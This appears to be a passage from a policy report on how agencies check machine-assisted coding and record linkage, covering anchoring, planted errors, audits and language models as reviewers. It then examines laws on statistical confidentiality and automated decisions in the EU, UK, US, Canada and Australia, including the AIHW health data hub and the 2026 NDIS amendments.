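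Statistics offices also have an advantage over benefits offices, because they can correct a total without finding every error in it. Suppose a checked sample shows that 4% of the people coded as bricklayers are really roofers. The office can move 4% of the bricklayers' total to the roofers' total without knowing which people were miscoded. In *Coding of survey responses*, an account of quality control at Statistics Sweden, Svensson prefers such adjustments to correcting only the sampled records. The adjustment doesn't help anyone who uses the codes person by person, such as a researcher who follows individual bricklayers.

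This reply to Green's objection works only if an agency that promises human review has also estimated what share of the machine's mistakes its reviewers catch.

### Which remedies work

**Independent decisions.** Hiding the first answer removes anchoring, but the reviewer must then redo the whole job. Lyberg and colleagues point out that this approach costs more, is harder to organise and still produces errors. A majority vote doesn't settle every case either. When two of the three coders in Harris and French's study outvoted the third, the expert, working alone, agreed with only the outvoted coder in roughly one case in six.

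The second reviewer has to decide without seeing the first decision. If both reviewers see the software's suggestion, it can mislead them both, and their agreement will make the codes look more accurate than they are. Beck and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the apparent quality of data in some earlier studies.

An agency can limit the extra work by repeating only part of the coding. The American office that Harris and French studied had two more coders independently repeat 10% of each batch, and recoded the whole batch if the original coder's error rate exceeded 5%. *A Model-Assisted Approach for Finding Coding Errors in Manual Coding* (2021) proposes using a model to predict which human codes are most likely to be wrong, so that the second coder checks those. This would catch more errors per hour than checking codes at random, but the agency would still need a random sample to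 estimate its overall error rate.

**Planted errors.** An agency can mix items with known answers into the ordinary work and count how many of the planted errors reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading such items through the whole task. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. Planting also makes errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and staff must remove them afterwards.

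The false-overturn rate is harder to measure because it is small. If reviewers wrongly change five of 1,000 items known to be right, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. That range includes 0.6%, the rate at which review stops helping in the opening example, so the agency would need several thousand such items to tell whether its reviewers were helping.

A random audit samples the items that software accepted automatically. Svensson describes a Swedish rule that took effect in 2011 and requires staff to independently recode at least 5% of the automatically coded records in a suitable survey at least once every three years. If the two codes differ, another person chooses between them. For codes assigned by people, the checks are continuous and large enough to estimate each coder's error rate.

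Three years is much too long an interval for a language model that a supplier can update at any time, though it may be sensible for a coding dictionary that changes only when staff edit it. Svensson also notes that the office had not yet decided what error rate would be unacceptable, and until it does, audit results will have no consequences.

The acceptable error rate should depend on who uses the codes. In Harris and French's study, 4.27% of the codes for individual conditions were wrong, but only 2.21% of the underlying causes of death were, because many of the wrong codes didn't affect the underlying cause.

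**Time limits.** Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, but in their fuller model slower participants caught more errors and also wrongly rejected more suggestions. They cite another experiment in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time, so a strict limit per item is probably a bad idea. A minimum time could just make people wait before they click "accept". Limiting the length of a session seems more promising, because the census matchers looked tired after lunch, but these experiments didn't test it.

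The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A statistics office that audits its coders already has those data and can share them with little effort.

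### Language models as reviewers

Language models can now do some of the reviewing, though their performance varies a lot with the task. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) presents 755,540 pairs of entries from sanctions data that analysts had judged by hand. The best language-model method reached an F1 of 98.95% against the analysts' decisions, compared with 91.33% for an older rule-based matcher.

That score measures agreement with analysts who had incomplete evidence. If the analysts and the model both mistook two cousins for the same man, the benchmark would count that as a success.

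Models did much worse at reading whole medical records. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from an American heart-disease registry, which staff normally answer by searching a patient's file. Human reviewers agreed with each other about 98% of the time, while 87% of the models' answers exactly matched the human consensus. Comparing two short entries is easier than finding the relevant note in a long, messy file, which probably explains much of the gap with the sanctions data.

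A language model may also add little to the reference material it receives. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models as reviewers of legal texts. It gave each model a registry of links to the relevant clauses and compared the results with a simple lookup in the same registry. Neither of the two capable models told faulty texts from sound ones better than the lookup did, even when the researchers had damaged the registry. The models recovered some of the missing links from the text but failed to catch about as many faults elsewhere. Some of their other objections may have been valid, but the test could not score them. Legal clauses are very different from job descriptions, but before an agency pays for a language model to check codes against the official index, it should still find out how many errors a plain search of the index would catch.

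Shared errors also matter when an agency combines a language model's verdict with a match weight. Suppose a record pair has even odds of being a true match, and the language model answers "same person" for 95% of true pairs and 10% of false ones. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises the probability to about 90%. But this calculation treats the verdict as independent evidence. If the linkage software wrongly favored a match because of a shared surname and birth date, as the Fellegi-Sunter model can with twins, the language model may do so for the same reason, and the calculation will count the same evidence twice.

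### When people see only the disagreements

An agency might have two systems judge every record pair and send staff only the pairs on which they differ. Suppose linkage software and a language model each judge 10,000 pairs and each get 500 wrong. The result depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sent to staff | 950 | 500 |
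| Errors that staff never see | 25 | 250 |

The second arrangement looks better to the people running it because the systems agree more often and staff have about half as much work, but ten times as many errors get through. Even if staff settle every disagreement correctly, half of the software's original mistakes remain. A low disagreement rate could therefore mean that both systems are accurate or that they are wrong about the same pairs, and staff can find out which only by checking pairs on which the systems agree. In a random sample of 1,000 such pairs, staff would expect to find about three errors in the first case and 26 in the second.

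People would review only the 5% of pairs that two machines had chosen, though the agency could still say that people review its results. If the screen displays both machines' answers, the reviewer is in much the same position as the expert in the 1980 study who saw two other coders' work and reported the fewest errors. Hiding the answers would be practical here, since staff would have to judge only 500 pairs from scratch.

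## Rules that keep statistical data out of decisions about individuals

However carefully staff review linked and coded data, some errors remain. Agencies can tolerate those errors partly because a legal rule limits the data to statistical purposes, so nobody may use a record to make a decision about the person it describes. The rule applies even when the decision would help that person. If a linked file suggests that Maria Rossi has untreated diabetes, an analyst may count her among the untreated but may not phone her doctor.

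### Three versions of the rule

The broadest of these rules is the sixth of the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), under which data that statistical agencies collect about individual people or companies "are to be strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". The resolution does not define a statistical purpose, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so the detail comes from national and European law.

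The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR, defines statistical purposes in recital 162, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles. Under this definition, a statistical purpose implies that the output describes groups and that nobody uses the output or the personal data behind it "in support of measures or decisions" about a particular person.

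Under recital 156, EU countries may limit a person's rights to correct or erase data held for statistics, or to object to their use. The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018) places Britain's exemptions from these rights next to recital 162's limit on using such data in decisions about individuals. The two belong together because a wrong birth date does a woman little harm if nobody acts on it, but a benefits office that used it could be basing a decision about her on a record she had no right to correct.

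*Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2022) defines a nonstatistical purpose as the use of identifiable data for any administrative, law enforcement or other purpose that "affects the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". A respondent can be an organisation, so the definition also protects a company from its regulator. The protection covers data that an agency acquires under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. The agency may disclose the data for another purpose with the respondent's informed consent, and it may help to prosecute someone who submitted false answers.

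All these rules protect only the data that an agency holds for statistics, so other organisations can still use the same facts from their own records. A hospital can treat Maria using its record of her diabetes, and a tax office can pursue her using her tax return.

### What the National Health Data Hub is for

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) runs the National Health Data Hub, which links records of Medicare claims, prescriptions, hospital care, aged care, disability services, vaccinations and deaths. AIHW's *Technical notes for the National Health Data Hub (NHDH)* (2025) limit the hub to purposes that the institute's ethics committee has approved, and state that it is "not to be used for administrative and/or compliance purposes".

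The AIHW says, for example, that nobody may use the hub to investigate misuse of medicines or Medicare services, or to report on an individual's diagnosis. Analysts also may not publish findings about a single person, even under a code number.

Under AIHW's *Governance protocols for National Health Data Hub (NHDH)* (2024), the ethics committee approved a range of uses in advance, so it does not examine every project. If a government project falls within that range, the hub's data custodian and a delegate of the ethics committee assess it. They then send it to an advisory committee of AIHW and the governments involved, which has ten working days to raise concerns. If nobody raises any, the project goes ahead, but projects that use Queensland hospital data also need Queensland's written approval. Research from outside government needs a further ethics approval.

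This is a reasonable way to handle a routine table of hospital readmissions. But the check on a project's purpose depends heavily on how the applicant describes the project, and most of the governments involved can approve it by not replying.

### How the AIHW separates names from health records

The institute starts with a list of people called the Enhanced Medicare Spine, which it builds mainly from Medicare's register. The list has names, birth dates and addresses but no diagnoses. Staff match each incoming dataset to this list, and each matched person receives a number that analysts see instead of a name.

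According to the AIHW, a state's own linkage unit matches that state's records where possible and sends back a de-identified map. For example, if the unit finds that hospital record H482 belongs to person 7731 on the list, the map contains only those two codes. The hospital's diagnosis file also uses H482, so the institute can attach the diagnosis to person 7731 without putting a name and a diagnosis in the same file.

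Some suppliers can't share names, so they send a linkage key made from parts of a person's details. The Australian guide *What is Data Linking?* gives the example of John Smith, a man born on 12 May 1970 with postcode 5623, whose key is MIHOH2597162. The first five characters come from his surname and forename, and the rest from his birth date, sex and postcode. Someone who knows how the key is built could work backwards from it, so the guide recommends encrypting it.

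AIHW's *National Health Data Hub Data User Guide* (2025) warns that people can recognise the person in a record that has no name, such as a 17-year-old widow with four children. The institute therefore removes postcodes and free text. Analysts get the month and year of an event, and must justify a request for the exact date.

Analysts work inside systems that AIHW controls and may not take screenshots or copy figures by hand. The hub's custodian must approve any result before it leaves. According to AIHW's *Frequently asked questions*, analysts must also complete training and sign a confidentiality undertaking before they start. Disclosing data in breach of the institute's founding Act is a criminal offence, according to AIHW's *Privacy Policy*. In the United States, wilful disclosure carries a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

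These measures make it hard to look someone up in the hub, but they do much less to control what happens to the knowledge analysts take out of it.

### What Australia's data-sharing law allows

Australia's *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* gives federal bodies a legal way to share data with approved governments and universities. It permits sharing to deliver government services, to inform policy and programs, and for research and development, but not for enforcement or national security. Unlike the statistical rule, it allows data to be used in decisions about individuals, because delivering services includes deciding whether a named person qualifies for a payment.

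| Use of a person's shared data | Allowed? | Is consent required? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding them that they need to do something | Yes | No |
| Deciding whether they qualify for a payment | Yes | Yes, except in some emergencies |
| Checking a payment they have already received | No | |
| Selecting them for a compliance check | No | |
| Research or policy analysis | Yes | Yes, with several exceptions |

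Whether a check is legal can depend on when it is made. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Data sharing purposes* treats checking eligibility before a payment as service delivery, but says checking it afterwards is likely to be enforcement. An official could therefore compare a woman's wages with her claim before paying her, but probably not afterwards.

This rule protects people from having shared data used to create debts against them, but not from having an application wrongly refused. The consent requirement gives some protection, though an applicant who needs the money may not feel free to withhold consent.

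A regulator may also use shared data to design a compliance program, but not to assess anyone's compliance. Recklessly using data in ways the Act doesn't authorise can lead to five years in prison. By penalising unauthorised use, the Act goes further than the American penalty, which covers disclosure.

The Act doesn't open the hub to benefits offices. It permits sharing without requiring it, so the institute can keep its stricter terms.

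### Groups, areas and money

A statistic can affect people's lives even when everyone follows these rules. Suppose a health service pays each district $500 a year per resident, and linkage errors cause a 1% undercount in a district of 100,000 people. The district loses $500,000 a year and its patients wait longer, although nobody has used a record to make a decision about any individual patient.

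Deciding eligibility by area has sharper effects. If clinics get a subsidy only where at least 20% of households are poor, an estimate of 19.8% excludes the whole district, including its poorest residents. The survey's margin of error may be several percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 20% or more.

Groups can also become very small. Sorting 25 million people by sex, ten age bands, 300 districts, 20 conditions and ten medicines produces 1.2 million groups, averaging about 21 people each. A policy aimed at one of those groups is close to a decision about its members. Disclosure checks would probably stop an agency from publishing data on the smallest groups, but they don't limit how narrowly a minister can target a policy.

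### From a statistical model to a named patient

A risk model built from linked data can make predictions about a named person without that person's record being moved. The following example, which uses the hub, is hypothetical.

1. An analyst applies to study which patients return to hospital within a year. The hub's limits on purpose apply here, and the custodian can refuse a project that openly aims to sort named patients. But the AIHW's examples of acceptable work include showing that it is feasible to predict early diagnosis, so a proposal to test whether prediction works would probably pass.

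2. On the secure system, software fits a formula to millions of records without names. The separation rules apply, and the analyst complies with all of them.

3. The analyst asks to take the formula out. A checker looks for anything that could identify a patient and finds four numbers, which reveal nobody. The custodian could still object to the intended use, but once a journal prints the formula, anyone can apply it.

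4. A hospital applies the formula to Maria Rossi, using only its own records.

5. The hospital phones everyone whose risk is above 30%. From this point, ordinary privacy law and the rules on automated decisions matter far more than the statistical rule.

The formula might look like this:

log-odds of return = −4 + 0.8 × (hospital stays last year) + 1.1 (if on five or more medicines) + 0.03 × (age − 50)

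Maria is 80, had two stays last year and takes six medicines. Her log-odds are −4 + 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.9 = −0.4, which is a probability of about 40%, so she gets a call.

The UN and American rules barely apply at step 4, because the UN principle covers individual data, the American definition covers data in identifiable form, and the four numbers are neither. The European Union's recital 162 is wider because it says that neither the personal data nor the statistical result should support a decision about a particular person. Read literally, that would stop doctors from using any risk formula produced for a statistical purpose.

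A developer could avoid the ban on using statistical data in decisions about individuals by calling the work scientific research. Recital 159 of the GDPR, which covers research, contains no such ban. If health research gives a reason to act in a person's interest, the regulation's general rules apply to that action. How a project is labelled may therefore matter more than what its model does.

If an analyst had obtained the data through the 2022 Act, the sharing agreement would have to prohibit using it for any purpose the parties had not agreed to. But several of the Australian Government's penalties do not apply to a copy of an output that has formally left the scheme. A formula released this way could be used in enforcement work for which the original data could not legally be used.

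A more direct route would be to score everyone in the hub and send the states a list of high-risk code numbers to turn back into names. The hub's terms clearly forbid that. There is a good reason to treat the list and the formula differently, because a hospital would learn from the list about prescriptions and treatment elsewhere that it didn't know about, while it learns from the formula only what usually happens to people like Maria. But Maria may get the same phone call either way, or the same refusal if an insurer uses the score.

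Errors in the linked data can also bias the formula's scores. English linkage rules once split homeless patients' records, which made their readmissions look rarer than they were. A model fitted to those data would underestimate homeless patients' risk of readmission, and a nurse checking its scores against the hospital's records would be unlikely to notice.

An agency can best control this route at the first step, the application. It could ask every applicant to say who might use the model, on whom and for what purpose, and make the model's release depend on the answer. Checking only whether the model identifies someone in the training data comes too late and doesn't address how the model will be used.

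### Arguments for using the data more freely

The strongest argument for looser rules is that they would allow earlier help. Suppose linked records show that 400 people left hospital after heart attacks and never collected their medicines. The AIHW can publish the number, and a health department can start a program for such patients, but nobody may use the hub to find the 400 and warn them. That restriction is hard to defend to a patient who then has another heart attack.

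In this case, though, the hub would be a poor way to warn people. At the end of 2025, its most recent data generally came from 2023–24, according to the AIHW's technical notes, so many warnings would arrive at least 18 months late. Linking pharmacies to family doctors would help these patients much sooner, and the patients could be asked for consent.

Governments also want to reduce fraud with data they already hold. When British ministers decided to keep the data-sharing powers in the Digital Economy Act, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that sharing between public bodies saves taxpayers millions. Local Government Lawyer's *Government to retain data sharing powers in Digital Economy Act* also reports that the Cabinet Office said respondents to its consultation had no privacy concerns about the new powers. This supports sharing administrative records under rules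 written for the purpose, but it is a weaker argument for using statistical files, which agencies make accurate enough for totals.

### Arguments for keeping them apart

An error that hardly affects a total can be serious for one person. Suppose an agency links a million benefit records to wage records, and 0.5% of the links are false. The 5,000 wrong wages will barely change the average, since some are too high and others too low. Now suppose a compliance team writes to everyone whose linked wages exceed their declared income. If half of the false links show such a gap, 2,500 people will receive letters about a stranger's wages.

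The other main argument for these rules is trust. Congress states in its findings in the U.S. Code that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 households in a survey include someone without legal residence, and half of those households stop answering because they fear deportation. The survey will then count 50 such households among 950, or 5.3% instead of 10%, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

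Congress's finding is asserted rather than measured, but the mechanism is plausible for surveys. It works differently for the hub, because patients can't refuse to answer when an agency copies their hospital records. They can still avoid care or lie to a doctor, and either would harm both them and the statistics.

The case for keeping files built for statistics out of decisions about individuals seems stronger than the case for using them. When the government has a good reason to act on individuals, it can usually link more recent records under a law that lets people see and correct them.

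### Pressure to pool data

Data sharing in the United States is testing how much the statistical rule protects people when governments pool other data. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another, as far as the law allows, to find waste and fraud. The next month, the tax and immigration authorities agreed on a procedure for immigration officers to request some taxpayers' addresses.

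Neither step repealed the confidentiality law for statistics. Title 44 requires agencies to give their data to statistical agencies on request, where practicable and legal, and it bars statistical agencies from sharing data collected under a confidentiality pledge for nonstatistical uses. But that ban does not cover tax, benefit and health records held by the agencies that run those programs, although other secrecy laws may protect them. By pooling such records, a government could build much the same linked file as a statistics office and use it to make decisions about individuals. People who hear that the tax service shares addresses may also doubt the Census Bureau's promises, even though different laws apply.

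New Zealand's statistics office runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database of linked records without names. Since 2024, the country's Social Investment Agency has used linked data to find groups likely to need help, fund services for them and measure the results. Researchers may not use the database to make decisions about a particular person or family, so the organisations that deliver the services have to find the people in those groups themselves.

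Measuring the results creates pressure to collect more personal data, because somebody has to record who received the help. In 2017, the country's Privacy Commissioner criticised a plan in an earlier version of the policy to make charities hand over details of individual clients in return for funding, and warned that it could deter people from seeking help. The government later dropped the requirement.

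Australian agencies hardly use the country's data-sharing law, which has led to pressure to loosen it. The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), by the economist Stephen King, concludes that the Act has not met its objectives, largely because it is complicated and lets agencies refuse any request. He recommends that agencies share data by default and refuse only in limited, reviewable circumstances. He also recommends opening the scheme to more kinds of organisation and refining the service delivery purpose. Simpler rules could help researchers a great deal, but the freedom to refuse also lets an agency stop a project whose stated purpose looks doubtful.

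The Act will lapse on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament amends it. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act* reports that the government is considering its response. Mondaq's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* says data sharing would continue after a lapse because most of it already takes place under other laws and agreements. The Act's ban on sharing data for enforcement has never covered those arrangements, so any similar limit depends on the terms of each one.

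## How the law tells support from an automated decision

The general law on automated decisions applies when a benefits office or a hospital uses a link or a score on a named person. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, lists five ways a computer can be used in a decision. It can make the decision, make an interim one, recommend one to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding. Record linkage is usually used in fact-finding, but it can still leave an official very little to decide, for example when the software finds that a pensioner is dead.

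These four examples test where each law draws its line:

1. A statistics office links hospital records to death records and publishes a death rate.
2. Software at a benefits office links Maria's benefit record to a wage record and shows the link to a caseworker, who decides whether to cut her payment.
3. A model scores people waiting for a home-care assessment by their risk of ending up in hospital, and staff assess them in that order.
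4. Software links Maria's pension record to a death record and stops her pension before anyone has looked at the link.

Almost everyone would agree that the first is not an automated decision about a person and that the fourth is. The laws differ on the second and third.

### SCHUFA and the score that was the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government or company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the automation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

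Losing a benefit easily counts as a legal effect. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, summarises EU guidelines that give entitlement to child or housing benefit as an example. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because read literally it would let an office avoid the rule by having a clerk press a button at the end. The EU guidelines rule out the crudest form of this by requiring the clerk to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

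In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

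The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The same gap could arise with linked data. If a linkage unit tells a benefits office that two records belong to Maria, and the office nearly always acts on that, the office may not know which details agreed. Article 22 isn't limited to predictions, so a court could plausibly extend the judgment's reasoning to a link, even though the judgment was about a prediction of someone's behaviour and a match weight predicts nothing about Maria. The court would have to decide what counts as "strongly", because the judgment sets no percentage.

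### Linking as preparation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things.

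A system on the list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The Act's explanatory recitals give examples that resemble work in a statistics office. Finding duplicates among a large number of applications is a narrow procedural task, and "linking data to other data sources" is a preparatory one.

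This exemption seems too generous for linkage. Although adding a missing postcode to a file is harmless preparation, a link that adds someone else's wages can decide the case. However, the exemption is based on the assumption in the recital that the output will have very little influence on the assessment that follows, so an office couldn't safely rely on the exemption where the link is the main evidence.

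The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their health, finances or behaviour. Giving someone a risk score is profiling, but matching two records probably isn't, because the match concerns only whether they belong to the same person.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

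### Britain's meaningful human

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

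The bigger change is that an organisation can now automate most significant decisions without qualifying for one of the three EU exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health records. A health service that wants to sort patients by a score based on their diagnoses therefore gains much less freedom than a lender does.

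Under the British regulator's long-standing guidance, the test is whether someone reviews the result before it takes effect and has the discretion to change it. In the second example, a caseworker who phones Maria's supposed employer is clearly involved in a meaningful way, but one who has 30 seconds and can't see why the software made the link probably isn't. According to the OAIC, the regulator also considers how far a decision affects someone's finances, health, reputation, job prospects or behaviour, so a long enough wait for home care could count as significant.

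### Canada starts from the official's decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of an official making an administrative decision about a client. A system is therefore still covered if it only assists a caseworker. The department must assess the system's likely impact and assign it to one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

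Sorting can count too. Canada's immigration department has published an impact assessment for a system that sorts visa applications before officers handle them.

The directive shouldn't apply to ordinary statistical programmes, because an agency that links records to calculate a death rate makes no administrative decision about anybody in them. This depends on how the agency uses the linked records, since statistics offices have no general exemption. The directive would apply if an office used the same software to decide which of its clients could have access to something.

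### Australia's "substantially and directly"

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and most larger businesses must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to the OAIC, the duty applies when three things are true:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to "do a thing that is substantially and directly related to making" one.
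- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that individual to do this.

"Substantially" means the program's output is a key factor in the human's decision, and "directly" means it has a direct connection with the decision. In the regulator's spreadsheet example, the duty applies if a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline and staff use the score to decide whom to help first. It doesn't apply if the formula only calculates a caller's age from her date of birth, because that calculation is not a substantial part of the decision.

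A record link can look like either. Technically it resembles the age calculation, since it just fetches a fact. In its effect it may resemble the hotline score, because a caseworker who is shown a stranger's wages has been handed the key factor. (Even an age calculation can settle a case if a payment starts at 67, so the regulator's example is less tidy than it looks.)

The privacy policy duty covers any computer program. The decision-making category in the government's AI policy uses almost the same words but leaves out software that follows fixed rules. An agency whose software cuts payments whenever name, birth date and postcode all match could therefore leave that software out of its AI statement, but would still have to mention it in its privacy policy.

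The regulator published its final guidance on 30 September (OAIC, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). The law firm Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports that, under this guidance, machine-learning outputs used in significant decisions will generally fall under the duty unless they are subject to extensive human oversight and control.

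That makes sense if oversight is thorough enough that the output is no longer a key factor. But it also gives an agency an incentive to describe its human review as extensive and disclose nothing, which would work against the rule's aim of transparency. An agency in doubt should disclose, because the three-part test has no exemption for human review and experiments give little reason to presume that checkers judge independently of the answer on their screen.

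The guidance is not strictly binding, but breaching the underlying duty can lead to civil penalties, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) states that the duty applies to every relevant decision made from 10 December, even if the organisation set up the program years earlier.

The benefit to people is modest. The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds they help with. Maria would learn that her benefits office uses software in decisions about payments, but not that it did so in her case. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty gives her no right to be notified, to request information or to contest the decision, though she keeps any rights she has under other laws. Western Australia's privacy law is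 stricter. Its rule on automated decisions, which was due to start in July 2026, requires the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the system on request and let them ask for human intervention.

### How much 23 agencies disclosed

Freedom of information law already requires federal agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. But when the Information Commissioner checked 23 agencies with power to automate decisions in October 2025, only four disclosed that they did so. They were the tax office, Services Australia, the veterans' affairs department and the health department, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it.

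The regulator also sorted the same 23 agencies by what an outsider could find out about their use of automation. Four disclosed that they used it, and outside evidence suggested that two more probably did, including the regulator with the automatic fee calculator. An outsider could not tell whether the other 17 used it.

An agency can have the power to automate decisions without using it, so these figures don't show that 19 agencies were hiding something. Some of the 17 may automate nothing. Because an agency's silence doesn't reveal whether it uses the power, the Commissioner recommended that every authorised agency state whether it does. None of the 23 had published guidelines or policies on how it automates decisions, and the Commissioner declined to rate any of them as better practice.

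Under the new duty, an agency whose privacy policy mentions no such decisions will be implying that it makes none, so readers should be able to infer more from the omission.

### When a computer may be "satisfied"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 774,000 Australians with disabilities. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described a bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the scheme. The bill has since passed, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026, dated 20 August and in force. The automation powers were to start on 27 August, the seventh day after Royal Assent, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing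 the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

An evaluative determination, such as whether somebody should get a wheelchair, involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026) describes a narrow way for a computer to make one. The head of the agency that runs the scheme must first issue a written procedure that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case outside them goes to a person.

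Many of these "states of mind" are routine. The law forbids paying a claim unless the agency's head is satisfied that it arrived on time and in the right form. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, even when it only requires checking a date. The agency handles about 660,000 claims a day, so people can't check them one by one. The department expects software to reject claims that are late, incomplete or above a participant's funding limit. It also gives the example of software approving low-cost equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

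Parliament listed four provisions for automation, mostly about claims and payments. The minister can add others through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. The department is considering adding the age and residency tests for new applicants.

The requirement for objective circumstances protects people far better against poor automated judgement than against bad data. Whether Maria lives in Australia is an objective fact, so it suits a written procedure. But if software answers the question by linking her application to an immigration record, it relies only on a match weight. A false link would produce a clear, objective but wrong answer, and the case would not look doubtful enough to send to a person.

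The Act provides remedies after an automated decision. The agency's head can replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable", for instance because the data were wrong, and must report each year on the kinds of cases in which this happens. If the law already requires a notice of the decision, the notice must include the fact that a computer made it. The House of Representatives also added a requirement to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate's later changes, listed in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), do not alter the automation powers, but they give participants 28 days to respond before the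 agency recovers a debt. Participants can use that time to point out that a record belongs to someone else.

The Act seems to preserve any right of appeal against automated decisions, although *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) says it removes that right. The department explains that the law treats a computer's decision as the agency head's own, so people have the same rights of review as they would for a human decision. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected more carefully that an automated decision would be harder to review, and he has a point. A decision is not invalid merely because the agency failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the program acts lawfully, or forgot to tell someone that a computer decided. The department wanted certainty for the thousands of automated decisions made each day. But this means a person has to show what was wrong with the decision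 itself, which is difficult without knowing how the program reached it.

None of these rules apply when software only helps a person decide. The department notes that a program can generally perform calculations or recommend an outcome without special authority.

The Act covers one scheme, and a general law is still some way off. In July the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, as the inquiry into the Robodebt debt scheme had recommended. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX listed the bill as before parliament that day.

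### The four examples compared

Here is how each test would probably apply. "Yes" means that the rule covers the example, which doesn't necessarily make it illegal.

| Test | Link in a national table | Link shown to a caseworker | Score that sorts a queue | Link that stops a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | No | Only if the caseworker relies on it strongly | Yes, if staff follow the order and waiting does serious harm | Yes |
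| EU, AI Act high-risk rules | No | Probably not, if the link is only preparatory | Yes, if the queue counts as a listed use | Yes, if the software is AI |
| UK, 2025 Act | No | Only if the caseworker's part isn't meaningful | Yes, if nobody meaningfully reviews the order and waiting does serious harm | Yes |
| Canada, directive | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Australia, privacy-policy duty | No | Yes, if the link is a key factor | Yes, if waiting does serious harm | Yes |
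| Australia, AI policy's decision-making category | No | Yes, if AI made the link and it substantially informs the decision | Yes, if the score comes from AI | Yes, if the software is AI |
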